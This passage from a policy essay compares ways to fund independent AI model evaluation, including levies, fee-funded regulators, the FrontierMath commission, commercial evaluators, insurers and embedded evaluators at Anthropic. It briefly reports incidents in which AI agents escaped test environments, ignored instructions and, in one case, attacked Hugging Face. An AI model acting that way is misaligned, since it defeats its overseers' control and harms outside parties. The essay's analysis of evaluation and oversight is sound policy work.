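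A percentage levy is easier to calculate than a fee based on workload, and it grows with the industry, but a company would owe the same amount whether it released one model or ten. A workload fee follows the cost of evaluation more closely, but it gives developers a reason to describe a new model as a minor update.

In all three plans, a neutral body assigns the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent non-profit run the fund and rotate the assessors who work with any one company. Under Kalkar and colleagues' much more detailed plan, an oversight body would first decide which evaluators were qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would then invite them to bid for each job with a written plan covering the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed. A committee would check their competence and security before comparing prices. The company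 could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, and would never see the findings. Evaluators would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

Kalkar and colleagues divide the money into five accounts:

- Core verification pays for the evaluations themselves.
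- A protected reserve pays for repeating tests, checking fixes and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators can veto this work.
- Shared methods and new entrants funds grants for training, proficiency tests and reusable methods.
- Public reporting pays for compiling and publishing combined findings.
- Administration and oversight covers the running of the system, including appeals and financial audits.

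They also specify who would see the results. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, as would a regulator or court when the company had something to correct. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. The public would get a statement for each evaluation covering what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. That would give buyers more information than most companies offer now, but it might not be enough to compare two models closely. Koivula and Tlaie say less about publication, but they want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference.

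### What 0.05% would raise

Applied to the largest technology companies in 2026, Koivula and Tlaie's rate could raise far more than they expected. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives planned capital spending of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is about $740 billion, and

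0.0005 × $740 billion = $370 million

That is 37 times the most that Congress allowed CAISI for 2026. It is an upper limit, because much of the spending has little to do with developing models. Amazon builds warehouses, and all four companies buy computers to run finished products or, in several cases, to rent to other firms. If a quarter of the total counted as model development, the levy would raise about $93 million. The companies would also have an incentive to classify as little of their spending as possible as model development.

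A more serious problem is that capital spending is a poor guide to who builds the strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from other companies. Rent is an operating cost, so a charge on capital spending would largely miss it. Two of the developers whose models most need testing could therefore pay very little, while the companies they rent from would pay whether or not they built leading models themselves.

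A charge on computing spending, whether the computers are rented or owned, would avoid this. So would a charge on revenue, which is easier to verify and already determines which companies several state laws cover. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would owe $10 million at the same 0.05% rate, however it obtained its computers. Either base would need rules for large companies with many other businesses, so that Amazon's charge, for example, would not depend on its grocery sales.

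Even a modest levy could pay for a lot of testing. If a hard test costs $2 million to build and lasts eight months, as assumed earlier, keeping one continuously renewed would cost $3 million a year. Ten per cent of the $93 million would therefore maintain three such tests, and ten per cent of the full $370 million would maintain twelve, not counting the cost of running them.

### Regulators that live on fees

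American financial auditing is the closest legal model for collecting the money. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 as a non-profit that inspects audit firms. Public companies above a minimum size must pay it an annual fee in proportion to their market value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. The board has been willing to criticise the firms it inspects. In 2024 its inspectors concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in about 39% of the audits they examined, although they deliberately examine many risky ones.

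The PCAOB is a weaker precedent for taking the choice of evaluator away from developers. Its fees pay for oversight of auditors, but each company still selects and pays its own auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, and separately calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fee like the PCAOB's but would also use it to buy the evaluations, whereas the PCAOB has never paid for companies' audits. A compulsory fee also does not guarantee that the body it funds will survive. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its duties to the SEC, though the provision did not become law.

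British financial regulation offers a way to pay for a single investigation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a "skilled person" review, in which an outside expert examines part of a firm's business. The firm pays, whether it or the FCA appoints the expert. An AI regulator could use this power when it had a particular concern, such as a model that behaved unexpectedly after release. Only the company that caused the concern would pay. But each review would cover one firm, and would happen after something had attracted the regulator's attention.

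There is much more evidence about drug-review fees. Since 1992, drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews of their products. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. Congress renews the programme every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate performance targets with the industry, such as deciding most standard applications within ten months.

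Reviews did get faster. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. In a 2003 study of drugs submitted since 1977, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded that more funding for FDA staff had shortened reviews, regardless of its source. Tax money could presumably have produced the same improvement, but for years Congress had not provided enough of it.

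It is harder to say whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. The General Accounting Office found that 3.1% of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees, and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after, were later withdrawn for safety reasons, a small difference. In 2008, however, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems than those approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but a larger study by Carpenter and others found the same pattern in 2012.

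On the other side, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs companies later withdrew had taken away at most about 56,000 years. If those figures are roughly right, patients gained overall, even if some rushed decisions were bad.

Critics also argue that the fees tie the FDA to the industry. A company owes the application fee whatever the FDA decides, so paying it does not buy an approval. But the industry as a whole helps negotiate what the FDA promises in return for the fees. In 2018, fees covered about 80% of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs, according to a 2020 review in *JAMA* by Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim. That dependence makes it hard for the FDA to walk away from a negotiation. For the first ten years, the law also restricted the fees to work before approval,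 so they could not fund monitoring of how drugs performed afterwards.

For AI, the deadlines look more dangerous than the fees. A developer would pay for a promise that testing will finish in three weeks, and evaluators would have to stop when the time ran out, even if they had just found something worrying. A legislature could reduce this danger by writing the fee formula into permanent law and letting evaluators decide how long they need. It would then lose some of the industry's goodwill, which helped get the drug fees through Congress.

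The FDA can also make reluctant companies pay, because they cannot sell a new drug until the agency approves it. No American AI evaluator has that approval power, so an AI fund would need another way to enforce payment.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, is a better model for producing knowledge that everyone can use. It studies how air pollution affects health, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry jointly fund it. The two sponsors often disagree about regulation, and each would have reason to distrust research the other had paid for alone. One independent committee chooses and oversees the studies, and a second, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the results.

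The arrangement faced a severe test in the late 1990s. The EPA had tightened its limits on fine-particle air pollution, relying partly on two studies that linked it to premature death. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential. The Health Effects Institute arranged for an outside team to re-examine both studies under a confidentiality agreement. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, even though car makers, who had an interest in weaker limits, paid part of the institute's budget.

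One episode does not prove that joint funding always works. The institute's job is also easier in one respect than an AI tester's, because a study of particles affects the whole industry and does not rank Ford against Toyota. A test that ranked one sponsor's model below a competitor's would strain the arrangement more. Still, the institute shows that companies can fund research they do not control and that the results can go against their interests.

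### Who pays under the new laws

American lawmakers have mostly chosen instead to rely on ordinary auditors or on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to check AI systems against set criteria. In the main laws that mention payment, the developer directly pays the firm that checks it.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Its new law, SB 315, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build models above a certain amount of training computation (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results (Illinois General Assembly). But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

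Illinois charges a levy of sorts by making covered developers share the cost of administering the law, but that money pays state officials, not evaluators. Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time, a tenth of the smallest annual contribution that Koivula and Tlaie propose.

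California's law is more permissive. The governor approved the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), on September 9. A state agency must set up a system for designating IVOs by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. A companion law creates a registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

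The California system is close to what the non-profit Fathom originally envisioned. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes companies voluntarily seeking a "gold standard" seal from an IVO. A state could add incentives, and an early version of SB 813 offered a strong one. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a history of the bill's versions, also records a proposal to charge IVOs and applicants fees to cover the state's costs. Legislators dropped both ideas. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

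Other states are still experimenting. Kalkar and colleagues list a Connecticut pilot with up to five IVOs, a Virginia study of the idea, and an Ohio bill for voluntary licences.

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The Commerce Department would license IVOs, and the largest developers would need an IVO assessment every six months. A wider group of large developers would need annual independent audits, according to BillTrack50. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records, and had not passed by December. It grew out of a June draft that would have required large developers to hire the IVOs themselves, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress keeps that arrangement, licensing would exclude unqualified evaluators, but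 each developer could still shop among the qualified ones.

OpenAI supports the bill, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported in September. That support makes passage more likely, but we can't infer from it whether OpenAI would also accept a fund that chose its evaluators.

### Audits of firms and tests for everyone

Most of these schemes would pay for audits of particular companies, and an audit does not necessarily produce a test that anyone else can use. An Illinois auditor has to determine whether a developer complied with the law, including its own published safety framework, and whether its internal controls work. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines an IVO assessment as a review of whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation are adequate. This work could be valuable, but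 an auditor could do much of it by reading documents, interviewing staff and checking results from existing tests.

If ten developers each paid $5 million a year for audits, the auditors would earn $50 million, but the supply of hard public tests might not grow at all. Some auditors would write new tests for their own use but would have good commercial reasons to keep them private. The new laws could therefore increase demand for hard tests without funding any public ones.

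Audits are also too infrequent to replace continuous testing. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at the leading labs. At that rate, an annual audit could cover six releases, and even one every six months would cover three.

The account for shared methods that Kalkar and colleagues propose comes closest to filling the gap, because its grants would produce work available to everyone on equal terms. But it would pay mainly for reusable methods, proficiency tests and training. A legislature that wanted hard test items would have to name them as a purpose and guarantee them a share of the fund. Otherwise the core account would probably take most of the money, because every company would be waiting for its own evaluation.

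The money might also go to other kinds of testing. Kalkar and colleagues think current proposals focus too much on catastrophic risks from leading models, and want more testing of AI in workplaces, schools and public services. That may serve many people better, but it would leave less money for difficult tests of what the strongest models can do. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two organise a project, FRAME, which provides shared testing methods and could plausibly apply for such grants. They therefore have an interest in the account, although their case for it is sound regardless.

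Money would also not guarantee access. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A fund could have paid for that time and made METR less dependent on a favour. But if OpenAI had charged its normal price, the money would have gone from OpenAI to the fund, then to METR, and back to OpenAI. A law that required developers to give evaluators free or at-cost access would let the levy pay for more evaluations.

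### Small firms and the risk of capture

A fixed charge would burden small companies most. A $500,000 evaluation would cost 0.1% of revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million and 5% for one that brings in $10 million. Existing fee systems avoid this by exempting small companies. The PCAOB does not charge companies below its size threshold, and the FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first drug application. The Illinois revenue threshold would also exempt nearly every start-up.

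Kalkar and colleagues want businesses that use AI to contribute eventually, as the system expands to cover them. But a fee for every deployment might discourage the careful local testing they also want to encourage, and a hospital that buys a chatbot creates far less risk than the company that trained the underlying model. A threshold is also imperfect, because a small developer can occasionally build a dangerous model. The simplest answer is to let the fund test such a model at the larger companies' expense. The fund would have to do the same for many foreign models that anyone can download, since an American or British levy may not reach their developers.

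Capture, in which the industry gains control of the body meant to check it, is a greater threat to the idea of a levy. Companies that provide all the money may lobby for a smaller budget, a narrow list of risks or evaluators who share their outlook. A weak scheme can be worse than none if it lends companies credibility. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

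The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* would limit industry money more strictly, arguing that only neutral, non-industry funds should pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested." This objection applies to part of Kalkar and colleagues' shared-methods account, because whoever writes a hard test also helps decide what counts as a dangerous result.

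The objection is strongest when companies can threaten to withhold their money. It is weaker against a compulsory charge that no company can reduce, just as paying taxes does not give a factory control over the pollution inspector. But the FDA's experience suggests that payers can gain influence as a group when the terms come up for renewal. A reasonable compromise would be for the levy to fund running evaluations and building test items, and for public money to fund the people who decide which risks matter and where to set the thresholds. The Health Effects Institute already combines industry and public money, and the public share for AI could be small, because deciding what to measure costs much less than measuring it on every new model.

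## The case for private commissions and paying customers

A company can commission a test as soon as it agrees on a price, whereas a levy needs a new law. Developers have far more money than government testers, and they control access to unreleased models. Their customers have reasons to pay too. If a good test helped a company cut its $20 million annual spending on AI models by a tenth, the company would save $2 million a year, the cost assumed earlier for a hard test. Investors want to check a start-up's claims before buying a stake, and insurers want to know a product's failure rate before setting a premium.

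Private arrangements can also move quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had let a team from the non-profit evaluator METR into its offices, and METR published an assessment three weeks later. By contrast, the AI Safety Fund took about a year just to choose its second round of grants.

### FrontierMath

The best-known private commission is Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Nat Friedman, an investor who used to run GitHub, paid for a pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the non-profit then approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical advice.

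OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It received the solutions to all but 50, for which it was to receive only the questions. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email or type them into online editors. Many people assumed from this that no AI company would see the material. Epoch AI acknowledges that many contributors did not know who was behind the project. Its contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them, did not do so systematically, and did not name OpenAI.

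Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. OpenAI gave permission shortly before December 20, when it announced its o3 model and reported that o3 had solved 25% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper that day, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers. It explained this in January 2025, after a post on an online forum prompted complaints, including some from contributors.

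Epoch said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train models on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had not used them to guide the development of o3. Critics replied that outsiders could not check either statement. They also pointed out that a developer can benefit from a hard test without training on it. A developer that can run the test as often as it likes can try many small changes to a model and keep those that raise the score.

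The Nobel laureate economist Paul Romer thought the held-out set was a sham. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that keeping back the solutions to the 50 problems protected very little, because if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve them, OpenAI could hire some too. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.

That prediction was wrong. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's December figure of 25% has innocent explanations, since OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, with more computing power, on an earlier set of problems. Still, anyone who relied on the December figure would have expected far too much of the released model.

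Romer's criticism of the held-out set was better founded, and the set's small size is a further weakness. If a model really solves a quarter of such problems, the standard error of its score on 50 of them is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.061

or about 6 percentage points. The score on the other 250 problems has some error too, so the gap between the two scores would have to exceed about 13 points before it was clearly more than chance. The held-out set could expose gross cheating but not modest inflation.

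Later results gave little sign of cheating. OpenAI also paid for Tier 4, a harder extension. In January 2026, Epoch reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held back. If OpenAI's access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the first group. That access also didn't stop Google's Gemini 3 Pro from setting the record on the main set in November 2025, with 38%.

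OpenAI paid for a test that lasted nearly two years, much longer than ARC-AGI-3 did on OpenAI's own setup, and Epoch's account of its search for funders suggests that nobody else was eager to pay. But the arrangement left some mathematicians feeling deceived and led many readers to doubt a score that may well have been honestly earned. Epoch AI has since promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose a benchmark's sponsors publicly without being asked. These rules address the secrecy, which caused most of the anger, but they still allow a sponsor to own the questions.

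### Companies that sell evaluations

A commercial evaluator does not have to depend on one sponsor. Several such evaluators now publish some results for free and sell more detailed ones.

Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings of AI models' intelligence, speed and price free online. It earns money from businesses that subscribe to more detailed reports on choosing and running models, and from AI companies that order private tests. Its founders say nobody pays to appear in the public rankings. The company also runs some tests from accounts that do not carry its name, in case a developer gives known evaluators a better model than it gives customers.

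Chatbot Arena began as a student-led research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and now calls itself Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into ratings. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of winning a vote by ten, the same ratio of points to odds as on CAISI's scale for Kimi K3. A model rated 100 points above another should therefore win about 64% of the time. Visitors use the models for free, and the main rankings are public. The company sells evaluations based on these votes to AI developers and other businesses. In January 2026 it reported that these sales were running at $30 million a year. Its customers include developers whose models it ranks, and one study has examined whether their private testing on the site distorts the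 rankings.

Scale AI makes most of its money by selling human-written data and related services to AI developers and governments. It runs free leaderboards with private test questions and helped create Humanity's Last Exam. It also built SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test that includes 276 tasks drawn from start-ups' private code, which an academic group would have struggled to obtain. Scale publishes the scores on those tasks without releasing the code. But in June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale, so a developer whose models appear on the leaderboards now owns almost half of the company that runs them.

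These companies partly answer the worry about appropriability. A free ranking advertises an evaluator's private work, so the evaluator can profit from the ranking even though it could never charge everyone who reads it. But it will still choose what to measure based on what its customers want to know. Developers want to know how they compare with rivals, and business customers want to know which model does their work reliably at the lowest price.

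### When the people who pay for accidents pay for the tests

American car insurers fund crash tests, separate from the government's, through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which generally buys cars from dealers, crashes them, and publishes the ratings. Insurers have an interest in accurate results because they pay when people are hurt, and a test that leads people to buy safer cars reduces claims. They gain nothing from a flattering score for Ford or Toyota. According to the IIHS, drivers of cars rated "good" in one of its frontal tests are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor".

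The institute also makes its tests harder. By 2012 most new cars did well in its existing frontal test, so it introduced one in which only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. Of the first 11 cars it tested, only three earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers soon improved their designs. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating and crashed them on the passenger's side instead. Only one did well enough to earn that rating again. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the tested side, which is the same problem as training a model towards a benchmark. Insurers had reason to check the passenger's side because they pay for injured passengers too.

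Fire insurers did something similar in the 1890s. William Merrill, an electrical inspector, came to Chicago around the time of the 1893 World's Fair, when electric wiring was new and caused many fires. He used insurers' money to set up a laboratory that tested wires and fittings. It later became Underwriters Laboratories ("underwriter" is another word for insurer). As it grew, it came to rely on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested.

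Some AI insurers already test the systems they cover. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold policies since 2018 that pay out if an AI product performs worse than its maker promised. It examines the product before insuring it. Armilla, a Canadian company, assesses a customer's system and arranges cover through Lloyd's of London against losses if the system's performance deteriorates. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that Friedman's investment firm backed in 2025, combines a published standard for AI agents with regular tests and insurance.

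This is similar in motive to the crash tests, but each insurer examines a particular customer's product to decide whether to cover it and at what price, whereas the IIHS tests the cars that most people buy and publishes the results. Car insurers could also draw on decades of claims to decide which crashes to reproduce, while AI insurers have few claims to learn from. Other insurers have reacted to that uncertainty by trying to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies, and in 2025 W. R. Berkley and Great American were among those that asked American regulators for permission to do so. Insurers that exclude these losses have no reason to pay for tests that might prevent them.

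### The promises of autumn 2026

Private spending on evaluation looked set to grow sharply in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments or ignored their instructions. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host outside evaluators with "employee-like" access (Kalkar and colleagues). *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that both companies were expanding such work amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

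Anthropic's first partner in embedded evaluation was the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards, and assess whether they behave as intended. Most outside evaluators see a model shortly before its release. Embedded evaluators are supposed to observe it during training and question the staff who make decisions about it, so they can check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

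Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISI's maximum for 2026. The two sums are not quite comparable, because the companies' money is for building "capacity", which could include a lot of hiring and training that Accenture can use for other clients. Accenture's shares rose 7% in late trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), so investors seem to have expected the work to make money.

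Anthropic funds the work directly, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company called pooled or government funding preferable in the same announcement. Anthropic is paying for the work itself because neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In an earlier deal, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models and that the two companies would sell services together.

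These ties are hard to reconcile with the conditions in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which rule out evaluators who own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has revenue of around $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing a $200 million contract. But a damning report on Claude could also hurt sales of Accenture's own services, a conflict that its size doesn't remove.

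Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which has long relied on donations, is different. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic has compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

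Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what falls within them. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian site InternetUA. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

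METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or redact anything it liked. Anthropic did neither, and the review's conclusions did not change. The reviewers describe their work as fairly light, since they relied entirely on one internal report.

The second was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had much deeper access this time and could share its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the narrow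 categories it had announced in October.

The evaluators with the weakest rights therefore published everything they had written, while those with better access had to leave out much of what they had learned. Deeper access shows evaluators more that a company wants to hide. METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers would most want to see that kind of evidence for themselves.

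The US government has encouraged other developers to make similar arrangements. On September 29, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the four-point plan as a continuation of self-regulation that emphasizes independent audits and internal controls.

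The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies have now agreed to some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by the end of January, when each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract before any testing is done.

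The developer generally chooses its evaluator in these arrangements, and Anthropic also pays Accenture. Control over publication varies more. Anthropic's terms with METR are fairly detailed, but when it announced the Accenture deal, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for how embedded evaluators should report their findings. Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publication already threaten the evaluators' independence. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with money, so even the largest private payer seems to regard the present system as temporary.

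### Who would buy a test for catastrophe?

Customers mostly pay to find out whether a model is useful to them. A bank will pay to know how well a model reads loan agreements, but it has little reason to pay to know whether the same model could help someone make a dangerous virus, because the answer would not affect its work.

Insurers ought to care more, since liability insurance makes them pay for harm to strangers, but every policy limits how much they pay. Suppose a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, and a good test, with the safeguards that follow from it, would halve that chance. The test would then be worth 0.0005 × $100 billion, or $50 million a year, to society, many times the $3 million a year it might cost to keep one hard test renewed. An insurer whose policy paid out at most $1 billion would save only 0.0005 × $1 billion,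 or $500,000 a year, which is less than the test would cost, so it would not buy it.

The developer has much more to lose. If an attack would destroy a company worth $300 billion, the same test would be worth $150 million a year to its shareholders, who should gladly pay $3 million for it. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would buy such tests, and helps explain why leading developers already do. But the argument assumes that investigators could trace the attack to the model, that courts or customers would then punish the company, and that managers under pressure to release a product would give enough weight to an unlikely disaster. A smaller developer has less to lose, even though its model might be just as useful to an attacker.

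Even a developer with all the right incentives only needs to know about its own model. Governments need to compare models, because an attacker can choose whichever one has the weakest safeguards. No single developer has much reason to pay for that comparison, or to publish an unfavourable result.

A legislature could create more demand by requiring insurance. American nuclear operators must carry $500 million of private liability cover for each large power plant, and after a serious accident they would all have to contribute to a second, much larger fund. Each operator therefore has a reason to worry about safety at the others, and their insurers inspect the plants. In return, the law caps the industry's total liability, so the public still bears the risk of the worst accidents. A similar rule for AI could give insurers a reason to fund tests together, as car insurers do, but they would first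 have to agree to cover losses that some have been trying to exclude.

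## The case for donors and non-profit evaluators

A donor can pay for a test that no customer, insurer or legislature has asked for. According to TIME, Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, partly because she felt a neutral outside organisation should develop AI evaluations. No law required such tests, and there was hardly a market for them. She founded METR, which began inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and has been funded mainly by donations.

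Donations also suit research that nobody would commission. METR's *Why donate?* lists work that donors made possible, including a study of how long a task AI agents can complete. METR timed skilled people on many tasks, then estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. That length doubled about every seven months for six years. In 2025 METR also ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. A company that sells coding tools would have had little reason to pay for that trial and even less to publish the result.

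Many of these gifts are unrestricted, so the evaluator can replace a test that has become too easy without asking the donor. Donors can also count benefits to strangers, so a foundation could find the catastrophe test from the last section well worth funding even though no insurer would buy it.

### What the non-profits accept from AI companies

Supporters often add that donor funding frees evaluators from depending on the firms they test. The extent of this independence varies a lot among non-profits.

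METR is the strictest about who funds it. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. It also receives a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. METR lists its donors but not how much they gave, so outsiders can't tell whether it could survive losing any one of them.

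METR does accept a lot of free model use, such as the model time OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation. Barnes adds in a fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that several labs provide free access for research even when METR is not evaluating their models.

Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining how AI systems behave, relies much more on people who work at the companies. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and none of its revenue came from the companies themselves. Under METR's rule, Transluce would have had to turn down that 38% of its revenue.

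An employee who donates has no obvious way to shape a report, but much of their wealth may be in shares that could lose value after a bad enough report. The 38% could also understate the connection, because Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who had left a month earlier with the same shares would not be counted.

Transluce's policy lets it charge developers for evaluations if it discloses the payment, though it had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. It owns no shares in AI developers. It bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including one held through a spouse or dependant.

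Epoch AI sells services to AI companies, and its published list of clients includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and the list shows two further OpenAI projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. When choosing clients, Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its clients.

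Epoch also invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, because it expects them to gain most in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, since an AI boom would probably make testing and hiring more expensive too. But it means an evaluator may own part of a company whose models it ranks.

The ARC Prize Foundation accepts donations directly from AI labs. Its *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* named five leading labs as new sponsors of ARC-AGI-3. Under the testing policy in *ARC Prize Verified*, sponsors cannot access hidden tasks, delay a result, or have special influence over the benchmarks. Staff and board members with an interest in a lab must withdraw from decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review the policy, but not every result.

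In a March 2026 version of *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, the ARC Prize Foundation told donors that some could join advisory groups and contribute to the criteria for future benchmarks, and that large contributors might be invited onto the board. Google headed the list of donors with $100,000. There is no sign that Google took up such a role, but the offer is hard to reconcile with a promise of no special influence. The foundation could remove the conflict by closing those roles to any company whose models it tests.

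### What the evaluators' own standard requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to replace this variety with common rules. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, so one of the evaluators the rules would apply to also leads the group that writes them. The Forum published its first standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

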